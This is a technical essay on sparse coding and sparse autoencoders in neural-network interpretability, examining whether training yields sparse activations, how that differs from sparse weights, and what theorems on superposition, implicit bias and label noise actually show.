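Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined dictionaries with more directions than the data have dimensions, which allow many codes to rebuild the same vector. For example, with the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2d₃ and 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂. Knowing that only one direction is active rules out the second code, but knowing only that at most two are active leaves both possible.

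Compressed sensing gives a precise condition for this when D is known. Suppose two codes z and z′ have at most k nonzero entries each and Dz = Dz′. Then z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D sends it to zero. If the zero vector is the only vector with at most 2k nonzero entries that D sends to zero, the two codes must be equal. In the example, the condition holds for k = 1 because no two of the directions are parallel. It fails for k = 2 because D sends (0.6, 0.8, −1) to zero.

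Real data contain noise, so practical theorems ask for more. The restricted isometry property requires that

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every sufficiently sparse v and some small δ, so that D roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. Another common condition is incoherence, which limits the dot product between any two directions. Both express the idea that the directions are spread out enough, and neither makes the codes sparse. A dictionary can satisfy them perfectly while every code in the data is dense, in which case the theorems do not apply.

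### From images to the activations of a network

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, moved the same problem to language models. In their version, x is an activation vector instead of an image patch. Their method section begins by supposing that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown directions. It then trains an SAE of the form

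z = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀz

to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁.

The rows of M are the dictionary directions, and each is constrained to length one. Without that constraint, doubling every direction and halving every entry of z would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The loss penalizes the L1 norm of z, the code for one input, and has no term that encourages zeros in M.

The penalty also distorts the code. If x consists of a single feature with strength s, then (s − z)² + αz is smallest at z = s − α/2, or at z = 0 if s is smaller than α/2. With α = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.9, and one of strength 0.05 gets the value 0.

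The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries, so training minimises reconstruction error alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write its encoder as z = TopK(W(x − b)). If a researcher chooses k = 32, no input has more than 32 active features, whatever the network represents. The researcher therefore sets the L0 of a TopK code rather than measuring it. How well the SAE reconstructs activations at that L0 depends at least partly on the activations themselves.

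### When the dictionary is unknown too

An SAE has to find D and z together, which requires stronger assumptions than finding z alone. One is that features vary in how they occur together. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, a single direction that combines them reconstructs the data just as well with fewer active entries, so no method could separate them.

In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) analysed a ReLU autoencoder much like the one above, but without the penalty. They assumed that the data have the form x = Dz, where the directions in D are incoherent and the code z is nonnegative, with at most hᵖ of its h entries nonzero for a small power p. In their largest simulations, h was 4,096 and p was at most 0.1, so each code had at most about two nonzero entries.

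They prove two things about an autoencoder whose weights are already close to D. First, its hidden layer identifies, with high probability, which entries of z are nonzero. Neuron i receives a small contribution from each of the other active features, plus nearly the full strength zᵢ when feature i is present. As long as few features are active, a suitable negative bias cancels the small contributions and leaves the signal from feature i above zero. Second, the average gradient of the loss is close to zero near D, so training would change the weights little once they are there. They do not prove that training from a random start reaches weights close to D.

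In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a modified training procedure, which keeps adjusting each SAE neuron's bias to control how often it fires, recovers all the true features. They describe it as the first SAE training algorithm with such a guarantee. Their data model again requires each code to be nonnegative with at most s nonzero entries.

These theorems are about training the SAE. The language model is already trained and only supplies the vectors x. The theorems assume that these vectors have sparse codes, so citing the theorems as evidence that language models have sparse features would be circular.

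### The toy model of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* is the usual reference for how a network, as opposed to an SAE, comes to store many sparse features in few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues generated inputs x with n entries and called each entry a feature. Every entry is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into m dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

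h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The loss is Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, so W corresponds to the dictionary and x to the code.

With n = 20 and S = 0.9, an input has 20 × 0.1 = 2 active features on average. About 12% of inputs have none, 27% have exactly one, and only about 1% have more than five. Elhage and colleagues trained models with n = 20 and m = 5. When S was 0, the model stored only the five most important features, each in its own dimension. As S increased, it stored more and more features in non-orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with five features and two dimensions. It stored two features when the data was dense, four at S = 0.8, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, at S = 0.9. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

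The case of two equally important features and one dimension shows why S matters. The model can use its dimension for the first feature and always output the average value of the second. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, so that the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x = (0.8, 0), the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. If x = (0.8, 0.5), they are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong by 0.5.

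With opposite directions, errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability (1 − S)². Averaging over the random values gives a loss of (1 − S)²/3. The loss for the dedicated dimension is (1 − S)/3 − (1 − S)²/4.

| S | Loss with a dedicated dimension | Loss with opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

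Superposition becomes the better of these two solutions once S exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. Elhage and colleagues made the same kind of comparison while varying feature importance, and found that the best solution switches abruptly from one arrangement to the other. Their trained models showed similar jumps.

S is a property of the data that the experimenter sets before training. Training changes W and b, so it determines how many features the model stores and in which directions, but it can't add a zero to x. The model also has nothing that favours zeros in h, which has no activation function. Elhage and colleagues say the synthetic data simulates properties they believe real features have. Later work treats S the same way. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the sparsity of real-world concepts among the model's assumptions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs,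 They Are Superposition* (2025), which uses 100 features and 20 dimensions, adjusts S to control the amount of superposition. The experiments show that sparse features lead to superposition in this model, but they don't test whether training produces sparse features.

### Reasons for believing the premise

Any given text leaves out most of what a text could mention. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline involves tennis, two players, England and a decisive victory, but almost none of the other topics a language model can represent. Olshausen and Field expected sparse codes for images for the same reason, which depends on the data and not on the training algorithm.

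The inference from rare topics in the world to sparse features in the network is less certain. It holds only if the network's directions correspond to something like the topics a person would list, and the rarity of the topics does not establish that. A network may also represent properties that every input has, such as a word's position in the text, though a few such dense features would not refute the premise.

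Another reason is that a layer can store many rare features together with little interference. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that features in such directions interfere only when they are active at the same time. In a layer with 512 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. If 20 features of strength 1 are active, their combined interference with an inactive feature is typically about 0.2, which a negative bias can remove. If 2,000 are active, the interference is about 2, twice the signal of an active feature.

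This argument relies on training to lower the loss, but not on which of several equally good solutions gradient descent finds, so it isn't an argument from implicit bias. Its premise is that the features are rare, and its conclusion is that a network would benefit from storing many of them.

The toy model gives little support to the idea that training selects sparse features because they interfere least. A rarer feature is also less useful, because ignoring it causes fewer errors. Elhage and colleagues started from the pentagon, with each feature active on 5% of inputs, and made one feature rarer. At first that feature took up less space. When it became rare enough, the model stopped storing it and arranged the other four in opposite pairs.

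Cunningham and colleagues argue that superposition can arise only if features are sparse enough. If so, evidence of superposition in a real network would also be evidence of sparse features. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* points out that superposition cannot be measured exactly in a real model without knowing the model's true features. An SAE can propose a list of features, but it does so by assuming they are sparse.

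The remaining reason is that the directions SAEs find often make sense to people. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe when a direction was active, then predict its activations on new text from that description. On average, the predictions matched the actual activations better for SAE directions in the residual stream of a small model than for its coordinate axes, random directions or the directions found by principal component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. It would be surprising for a method that looks for sparse structure to find meaningful directions if activations had no such structure.

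This is evidence about a trained network, but it doesn't show that the training algorithm made the features sparse. The L1 penalty produced some of the sparsity, just as Olshausen and Field's penalty made the weights of their random patterns peak around zero. The text given to the network may account for much of the rest. Attributing sparsity to training would require comparing the network with an untrained one given the same text.

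### Whether recent theory derives sparsity from training

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations perfectly and still get the features wrong. In one example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third largely cancel, leaving the activation vector (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's code, (0.5, 0.2, 0), reconstructs this vector exactly but has two active features instead of the true three.

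An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs perfectly with a code that is sparser than the true features. Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the true features in the limit S → 1, where almost every input has at most one active feature. With 20 features at S = 0.9, about 61% of inputs have two or more. They propose a reweighted loss for intermediate values of S because, they say, the sparsity of the true features "is not controllable through training". They state this as a premise and do not analyse the network's training.

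Nelson and colleagues ask whether two SAEs trained on the same activations would agree. They construct dictionaries for which two SAEs can learn the same directions but still disagree, because different encoders can assign different sparse codes with equal accuracy. They also show that the directions and codes nearly agree when reconstruction is good, the data contain enough different combinations of features, and the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations that occur in the data. TopK or a similar function makes the codes in these results sparse, so agreement between two runs would show that the sparse description is stable, but not that the network's own features are sparse.

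Peng and colleagues instead treat the premise as a postulate with testable consequences. They assume that an embedding, the vector a model uses to represent a whole text, has the form Az, where z has at most K nonzero entries and the dictionary A roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. They prove that if the features occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce the embeddings exactly with fewer than K active features per text. A dictionary with fewer directions than A would need at least 2K active features for some text. Peng and colleagues state explicitly that this theorem does not prove that such features exist.

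One study derived the prediction that small SAEs should find the most common features and larger SAEs should keep them, and tested it on two embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. These results are better evidence for sparse structure than a low L0, because nothing in the SAE's objective forces dictionaries of different sizes to agree. They don't show whether training created the structure or it was already present in the text.

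Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, come closest to deriving the premise from training. In their setting, latent variables z determine the input, and the probabilities of its possible labels depend on z only through A*z, where the matrix A* may have fewer rows than there are latents. A network maps the input to a hidden vector and predicts the label from it with a linear readout. If the hidden layer has enough dimensions, then in any network that minimises the standard classification loss, the part of the hidden vector that the readout uses equals Az for some matrix A. Zhou and Klindt also prove that A and A* send exactly the same vectors to zero. So if A* maps different k-sparse latent vectors to different outputs, A does too, and a sparse coding method can recover a k-sparse z from the network.

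The theorem gives a reason why training would preserve sparse latents in recoverable form, but Zhou and Klindt assume that the latents are k-sparse. Suppose there are three latents and the labels depend on z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. The latent vectors (0, 0, 2), (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1) all give (2, 2). If the data never contain more than one active latent at a time, only (0, 0, 2) is possible, so it can be recovered from the network's representation. If the data contain dense vectors, it cannot be recovered. The best encoder is linear in the latents for any distribution of z, so minimising the loss leads to the same kind of encoder for sparse and dense latents. This result also concerns only the minimum of the loss, not the path that gradient descent takes to one.

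A second theorem by Zhou and Klindt connects features to neurons. If activations cannot be negative, the layer has exactly as many neurons as latents, and training favours small activations (through weight decay, for example), then under some further conditions each neuron ends up proportional to a single latent. Favouring small activations aligns the features with the neurons, but each neuron is active exactly as often as its latent. The latents in this theorem follow exponential distributions, which produce many values near zero but almost never zero itself, so the hidden vector would have an L0 equal to the number of neurons on practically every input.

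## Worked examples: neither sparsity implies the other

None of the results so far derives sparse activations from sparse weights, or the reverse. A single ReLU layer shows that any such derivation needs assumptions about the biases and the inputs. The calculation is elementary and does not come from a paper.

Suppose a layer h = ReLU(Wx + b) has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians, and each row of W has length one. A neuron with bias b then has a Gaussian pre-activation with mean b and variance one, so it is active with probability Φ(b), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% for a bias of 0 and 2.3% for a bias of −2. The weights affect it only through the length of their row, so with that length fixed at one, the number of zero weights has no effect.

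The identity matrix gives each neuron one nonzero weight. By contrast, a Hadamard matrix, which is a square array of 1s and −1s with orthogonal rows, has no zeros. Dividing a 1024 × 1024 Hadamard matrix by 32 gives each row length one.

| W | Share of weights that are nonzero | Neurons active at bias 0 | Neurons active at bias −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.1% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Hadamard, divided by 32 | 100% | 50% | 2.3% |

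With a bias of +2, either matrix leaves 97.7% of the neurons active on average. Both matrices have orthonormal rows, so Wx has the same distribution in both cases, and one cannot tell from the recorded activations which matrix produced them.

Removing weights can still change the activations by changing the row's length. If a row's weights all have the same magnitude, setting half of them to zero without rescaling the rest shortens the row by a factor of √2. At a bias of −2, the neuron is then active on 0.2% of inputs instead of 2.3%. At +2, it is active on 99.8% instead of 97.7%, and at 0 it is still active on half. An experiment that prunes weights and then counts active neurons therefore has to control for row length.

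Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, use the same calculation to design networks with dense random weights and a chosen share s of zero activations. If the pre-activations have variance q, the ReLU needs a threshold of √q·Φ⁻¹(s), or about 1.04 for s = 0.85 and q = 1. They show that with this threshold, at the weight scale very deep networks need for training, a chance increase in the variance grows exponentially from layer to layer. Capping the size of the activations prevents this. At 85% sparsity, their fully connected networks with a cap matched the accuracy of ordinary ReLU networks. Their convolutional networks with a cap matched it at 70% sparsity but lost about 4% at 85%.

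Sparsity of this kind can last through training. *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies a ReLU layer of m neurons with dense Gaussian weights, in which every bias starts at −B. The number of neurons active on an input is then at most on the order of m·exp(−B²/2). With a million neurons, the largest B the paper's convergence theorem allows is about 2.63, which leaves about 0.4% of them active on an input of length one. The paper proves that activations stay sparse throughout training in the kernel regime, where weights and biases move so little that few neurons switch on or off. The initial biases create this sparsity, and the weights remain dense.

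The two sparsities can vary separately, and hardware designers exploit this. As *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models* (2024) explains, if a share λ_w of the weights and a share λ_a of a layer's inputs are nonzero, multiplying them takes λ_w·λ_a of the usual operations. For example, if 10% of the weights and 10% of the inputs are nonzero, the layer needs 1% of the operations. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021) reports gains of up to 100 times in throughput and energy efficiency from combining the two sparsities on programmable chips.

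### One support or many

Suppose a linear predictor has 20 nonzero weights out of 10,000, and a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 20 are active on each input. Given a single dense input, the predictor adds up 20 nonzero terms βᵢxᵢ, and the dictionary also adds up 20 nonzero terms, zᵢdᵢ. Counting the nonzero terms on one input therefore does not distinguish the predictor from the dictionary.

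Over many inputs they differ greatly. If each input activates a random 20 of the 10,000 features, the expected number of different features activated after N inputs is 10,000 × (1 − 0.998ᴺ).

| Inputs seen | Weights the predictor has used | Features the dictionary has used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 1,814 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 8,649 |
| 5,000 | 20 | Almost all 10,000 |

The predictor has one support, while the dictionary has "10,000 choose 20" possible supports, about 4 × 10⁶¹, by the same count that *Multi-Layer Sparse Coding* (2018) uses for sparse codes. An engineer could delete 9,980 of the predictor's inputs without changing any output, but deleting any dictionary feature would damage some reconstruction. The predictor's terms also stay within a 20-dimensional subspace, whereas the codes eventually span all 10,000 dimensions.

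The two kinds of sparsity can coexist. Suppose a predictor reads the dictionary's code and has nonzero weights on 20 of the 10,000 features. If both those 20 features and the 20 active on a given input are random, their expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04, so on about 96% of inputs no active feature has a nonzero weight and the predictor's weighted sum is zero.

### What sparse weights can preserve

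Sparse weights do imply sparse activations when the input code is also sparse. Suppose a code z has k nonzero entries and each column of W has at most c. The product Wz is a weighted sum of k columns, so it has at most kc nonzero entries. The bound still holds after a ReLU with biases of zero or less, because a neuron with zero input outputs ReLU(bⱼ) = 0. With k = 20 and c = 5, at most 100 of 10,000 neurons are active.

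The bound rises to 500 active neurons in a second layer of the same kind, 2,500 in a third, and 12,500 in a fourth, which is more than the layer contains. The bound also fails if the biases are positive. A bias of 0.1 on every neuron would activate all the neurons whose inputs are all zero, at least 9,900 in the first layer.

A high overall fraction of zeros in W also doesn't guarantee sparse activations. Suppose a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix has 1s in its first column and zeros everywhere else. Only 0.01% of its weights are nonzero, and each neuron has just one incoming connection. With zero bias, however, all 10,000 neurons fire whenever the first feature is positive. The bound depends on the number of neurons each feature connects to rather than the number of inputs per neuron.

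Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, give a version of the bound for convolutional dictionaries, with counts taken over local stretches of the code and an extra constant. In their model, a dictionary D maps the code z of a deeper layer to the code Dz of the layer before it, and both codes are supposed to be sparse. They show that if D is dense, with random Gaussian entries, every entry of Dz is nonzero with probability one, even when z has only two nonzero entries. They therefore penalise the number of nonzero entries in the dictionaries instead of penalising the intermediate codes.

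This argument comes closest to deriving sparse activations from sparse weights, but it requires a sparse input code. If k equals the full length of the input, the bound kc is uninformative. In the two-by-two example, the Gaussian inputs were dense and multiplying them by the identity matrix left them dense, so every zero in the output came from the sign of a pre-activation.

### One equation, two unknowns

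The likeliest mathematical source of confusion is the lasso, the standard name for least squares with an L1 penalty. In regression it chooses weights β by minimising

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁.

In sparse coding, as *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023) sets out, it chooses the code of one input by minimising

½‖x − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁.

The formulas are identical up to the names of the variables, but the variables refer to different things.

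| | Regression | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Known matrix | Training inputs, one row per example | Dictionary, one column per feature |
| Known vector | Targets, one per example | A single activation vector |
| Unknown vector | Weights | Code for that activation vector |
| How often one solves it | Once per data set | Once per input |
| Meaning of a zero | The model never uses this input variable | This feature is absent this time |

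The theorems on diagonal linear networks have the same ambiguity, because the solution they describe in the small-initialisation limit also minimises an L1 norm subject to a linear equation. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) applies that result to regression coefficients. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2021), in *More is Less*, apply it to compressed sensing, where the unknown is a signal such as an image and no network is needed. They write the unknown as uᴸ − vᴸ, entry by entry, and bound how far the L1 norm that gradient flow reaches can exceed the minimum, given the starting values.

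The implicit-bias theorem applies unchanged when the unknown is a code. Let D be a fixed dictionary, x one activation vector, and z = u² − v² the code, with every entry of u and v starting at a small α and following gradient flow on ½‖x − Dz‖². For example, in the earlier dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1.2, 1.6) has the exact codes (1.2, 1.6, 0), with an L1 norm of 2.8, and (0, 0, 2), with an L1 norm of 2. Solving the equations for α = 0.001 gives a code of about (0.03, 0.04, 1.96), and the flow approaches (0, 0, 2) as α shrinks.

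For large dictionaries, the guarantee can require very small starting values. Suppose the minimum-L1 code has 20 active features out of 10,000, each of strength 1. For z = u² − v², the bound of Chou and colleagues guarantees an L1 norm within 10% of the minimum only if u and v start at about 10⁻²³. For z = u³ − v³, a starting value of about 0.006 is enough.

### Why a forward pass does not optimise the code

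Ordinary training adjusts only W. The activations on a given input are computed from W and that input by a fixed formula. The implicit-bias theorem applies to whatever variable gradient descent updates, so for an ordinary network it applies to W.

Suppose a one-layer encoder uses the small dictionary's three directions as its weights. For the input (1.2, 1.6), the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so with no bias all three features are active. A bias of −1.7 would leave only the third active, as desired, but the encoder would then miss the first feature when it occurs alone with strength 1.2.

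*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind. In its data model, each feature is independently present or absent, and x is the sum of the present features' directions plus Gaussian noise. If one feature's direction is neither orthogonal nor parallel to another's, no function of a single weighted sum of x's entries can give the exact probability that the first feature is present.

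A short calculation with Bayes' rule shows why. With two features, each present with probability π, and noise of variance one, the odds that the first is present are

π/(1 − π) · exp(d₁·x − ½‖d₁‖²) · [1 − π + π exp(s − d₁·d₂)] / [1 − π + π exp(s)],

where s = d₂·x − ½‖d₂‖². If d₁·d₂ = 0, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds depend only on d₁·x, which one neuron can compute. Otherwise they also depend on d₂·x. When there is strong evidence for the second feature and the directions overlap positively, the fraction approaches exp(−d₁·d₂) and the first feature becomes less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it requires the features to compete for the same evidence.

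Iterative methods let them compete. One of the simplest, ISTA, repeatedly improves the code by adding a correction for the remaining error and subtracting a threshold. For nonnegative codes, each step is

z ← ReLU(z + η(Dᵀ(x − Dz) − α)).

Starting from z = 0, the first step gives ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηα), which is a ReLU layer with a negative bias. In the example, with η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, this step gives (0.55, 0.75, 0.95), and it takes about 100 steps to reach the lasso solution (0, 0, 1.9). A one-layer encoder of this kind therefore corresponds to the first step of a sparse coding algorithm, before active features start to reduce each other's activations.

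*Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) extends the correspondence to whole networks. It shows that the forward pass of a convolutional ReLU network is identical to a thresholding algorithm that estimates one code per layer. It also proves that the forward pass recovers estimates of the true codes if those codes are sparse enough. The paper takes the weights as already trained, so the result explains how a network could read out sparse structure in its input, but not how training would produce such structure.

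Other researchers build the iterations into the network. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) introduced LISTA, which turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into layers and trains their weights to predict sparse codes. One version reached the same error as an established algorithm with a tenth of the computation. *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021) proves that the codes in such a network converge to the lasso solution once the correct support has been identified. It also finds that these codes are biased relative to the true codes, as 1.9 is relative to 2 in the example.

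*On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) combines the two roles of the lasso. Each prompt contains examples of a linear rule with sparse weights β, and the paper constructs a transformer whose forward pass estimates β with a LISTA-type algorithm. β is therefore both the weight vector of the regression problem and a quantity the transformer must compute anew for each prompt. The construction shows what a transformer can implement, but the sparsity of β comes from the task.

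Vafaii and colleagues come closer to the hypothetical case. Their SAE has no encoder and finds each input's code by a gradient flow in which overlapping features suppress one another, but an explicit prior probability for each feature still favours sparse codes. They also cite controlled experiments showing that better optimisation of the code does not compensate for a poor dictionary. Replacing an ordinary SAE's encoder with iterative inference, while keeping its dictionary, failed to close the gap in recovering the true features.

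All these methods make the codes sparse with a penalty, threshold or prior, and none unrolls the flow for z = u² − v². Each step of that flow multiplies u and v by factors that depend on the remaining error, whereas an ordinary ReLU layer adds its inputs and applies a threshold. A network could be designed to do these multiplications, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary network to learn them.

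### Sparse features with dense connections

Circuit sparsity can fall as feature activation sparsity rises. The toy model of superposition computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the entries of U = WᵀW connect each input feature to each output feature. The model's task is to copy its input, so the ideal U would be the identity matrix. In the five-feature, two-dimensional model of Elhage and colleagues, U has only 2 nonzero entries out of 25 when the features are dense. When the features are sparse enough that their directions form a pentagon, all 25 entries are nonzero, because no two of those directions are orthogonal.

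Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted entries interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a research note from Anthropic. In their basic example, 100 features share 20 dimensions and each is active on 2% of inputs, so about two are active at a time. The ideal circuit has 100 connections, one from each feature to itself. A model that stores every feature must also have at least 400 interference weights, by a counting argument that is not in the note. At most 20 directions in 20 dimensions can be mutually orthogonal, so by Turán's theorem in graph theory, at least 200 pairs of features must overlap. Each pair accounts for two entries of U. The model would reach this minimum only if the features lay along 20 orthogonal lines, five to a line. In a more even arrangement, nearly all 9,900 off-diagonal entries are nonzero.

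Whether such a circuit is sparse depends on what counts as a connection. Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as real connections in the model, but essentially noise. One of their tests removes a single entry of U and measures how much the loss rises. Another compares two models trained from different random seeds. The intended connections are clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights of one do not predict those of the other.

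A cut-off on weight size does not always separate intended weights from interference weights. Olah and colleagues also trained a model to approximate a circuit with few connections among 128 features, using 16 dimensions, and found that the two kinds of weights overlapped in size. However, the features in that model were not sparse, since each was active on 30% of inputs and about 38 were active at once.

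Olah and colleagues call their experiments very preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them. But the counting argument holds however the model was trained, because at least two of any 100 nonzero directions in 20 dimensions must overlap, no matter how rarely the features occur.

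## Mathematical arguments that training makes activations sparse

Sparse weights do not imply sparse activations, so any argument that training makes activations sparse has to be based on the activations themselves. Several papers attempt this for ReLU neurons, and most of them rely on flatness, which is how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Inactive neurons seem to help with flatness because a small change to a neuron's incoming weights does not affect the network's output on inputs where the neuron stays inactive.

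### What label noise penalises

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a squared loss and label noise (random errors in the targets). Their theorem covers networks of any width and depth with smooth activation functions. Once the network f fits the data, the noise moves the parameters θ toward lower values of

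R(θ) = Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to θ and the sum runs over the training inputs. (Blanc and colleagues divide by the number of inputs, which changes none of the comparisons below.) The parameters settle where R cannot fall any further without spoiling the fit.

The noise has this effect because it keeps the parameters jittering around an exact fit. Each wrong target pushes θ along some ∇f(xᵢ), and the loss pulls it back. For a small learning rate η, the jitter settles to the same variance s², proportional to η, in every direction that affects the predictions. A jitter of δ changes the prediction on xᵢ by about δ·∇f(xᵢ), whose average square is s²‖∇f(xᵢ)‖². The average loss is therefore higher where R is higher, so training drifts toward lower R. This drift is slower than ordinary training by a further factor of η.

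When the model fits the training data exactly, R is proportional to the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter, a common measure of flatness. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) derives the same penalty for general networks by an approximate argument.

In a diagonal linear network with coefficients βₖ = uₖvₖ, the squared gradient on an input x is Σₖ xₖ²(uₖ² + vₖ²). For a given βₖ, the smallest possible value of uₖ² + vₖ² is 2|βₖ|, so label noise penalises a weighted L1 norm of the coefficients, which is consistent with the earlier calculation with finite steps.

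In a two-layer ReLU network, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), the penalty involves the activations. The derivative with respect to aⱼ is the neuron's activation. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx if the neuron is active and zero otherwise. For inputs of length one, neuron j therefore adds

‖σ(Xwⱼ)‖² + aⱼ²nⱼ

to R, where σ(Xwⱼ) lists its activations on all training inputs and nⱼ is the number of inputs on which it is active. The term aⱼ²nⱼ charges the neuron aⱼ² for each of those inputs. This looks like a penalty on activity, and so like a reason for neurons to fire rarely.

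### A test of the penalty

The following calculation does not come from Blanc and colleagues. As before, wⱼ and aⱼ can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the network's function. At the scale that minimises R, a neuron active on n inputs costs

2|a| · ‖σ(Xw)‖ · √n.

The table compares three ways a layer of 100 neurons can exactly fit 100 mutually orthogonal inputs of length one, each with target 1.

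| Network | Neurons active on each input | R |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron active on every input, the other 99 zero | 1 | 200 |
| 100 neurons, each active on a different input | 1 | 200 |
| 100 identical neurons, all active on every input | 100 | 200 |

The single neuron has a = 1 and an activation of 1 on each input, so its penalty is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. When each of 100 neurons handles one input, the penalty is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 per neuron, or 200 in total. The identical neurons each have an output weight of 0.1 and an activation of 0.1, so their penalty is also 2 per neuron.

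No exact fit can have R below 200. If a neuron is active on n inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that ‖σ(Xw)‖√n is at least the sum of its activations, with equality when those n activations are the same. Summing this bound over the neurons shows that R is at least 2Σ|yᵢ| for any exact fit to targets yᵢ. Adding trainable biases to the hidden neurons multiplies every value of R by √2, so the comparisons stay the same.

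The penalty is therefore no lower for many rarely active neurons than for one that is always active, and no lower for one active neuron per input than for 100. Lowering n reduces the penalty on a neuron whose weights stay fixed, but if the network still has to fit the data, other neurons have to make up the missing output, and the penalty on them cancels the reduction.

The penalty does discourage two other things. The first is variation in a neuron's activation across the inputs on which it fires. If two orthogonal inputs have targets 1 and 3, the penalty is about 8.9 for a single neuron with activations 1 and 3, and 8 for two neurons that each fire on one input. It is also 8 if one neuron contributes 1 to the output on both inputs and another adds 2 on the second, so the penalty still does not favor rare firing itself.

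The other is cancellation. If one neuron contributes 2 to an output and another contributes −1, their combined penalty is 6, compared with 2 for a single neuron that contributes 1. A randomly initialised network has many neurons that cancel this way, so label noise may well silence some of them. But the network of 100 identical neurons has no cancellation and no silent neurons.

Gradient descent also has difficulty reducing the activity penalty aⱼ²nⱼ through wⱼ. A small change in wⱼ usually leaves nⱼ unchanged, so the penalty has zero gradient in wⱼ except where the neuron is about to switch on or off. The pressure on wⱼ comes from ‖σ(Xwⱼ)‖², which makes activations smaller. This fits a remark by Blanc and colleagues that the effect disappears in theory and in practice if only one layer of a ReLU network is trainable. The activations are constant when only the output weights are trained,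 and if training changes only the incoming weights, the remaining term aⱼ²nⱼ is locally constant.

### What Blanc and colleagues show about simple networks

Their general theorem does not cover ReLU directly, since it requires bounded derivatives up to third order. For two-layer ReLU networks with a single input variable, they treat the slope of ReLU at its kink as zero and prove separately that if the network's function switches between curving upward and downward more often than the data require, some tiny change to the parameters lowers R while keeping the fit. When they trained such networks on 12 points, runs with label noise ended in simple functions made of straight pieces, while runs without it gave functions that varied with the starting weights.

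This theorem concerns the function's shape, not how often neurons fire. A function with few kinks can come from neurons that are all active on the same input.

Blanc and colleagues do use the word "sparse" for a third case, a two-layer network with tanh or logistic activations and a single training example. For tanh, they prove that at a local minimum of R among networks that fit the example exactly, each hidden unit contributes either nothing or the same amount as every other contributing unit. The theorem does not determine how many units contribute. With only one example, a unit whose activation is zero could be inactive on every input or only on that one.

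### Large steps as a source of label noise

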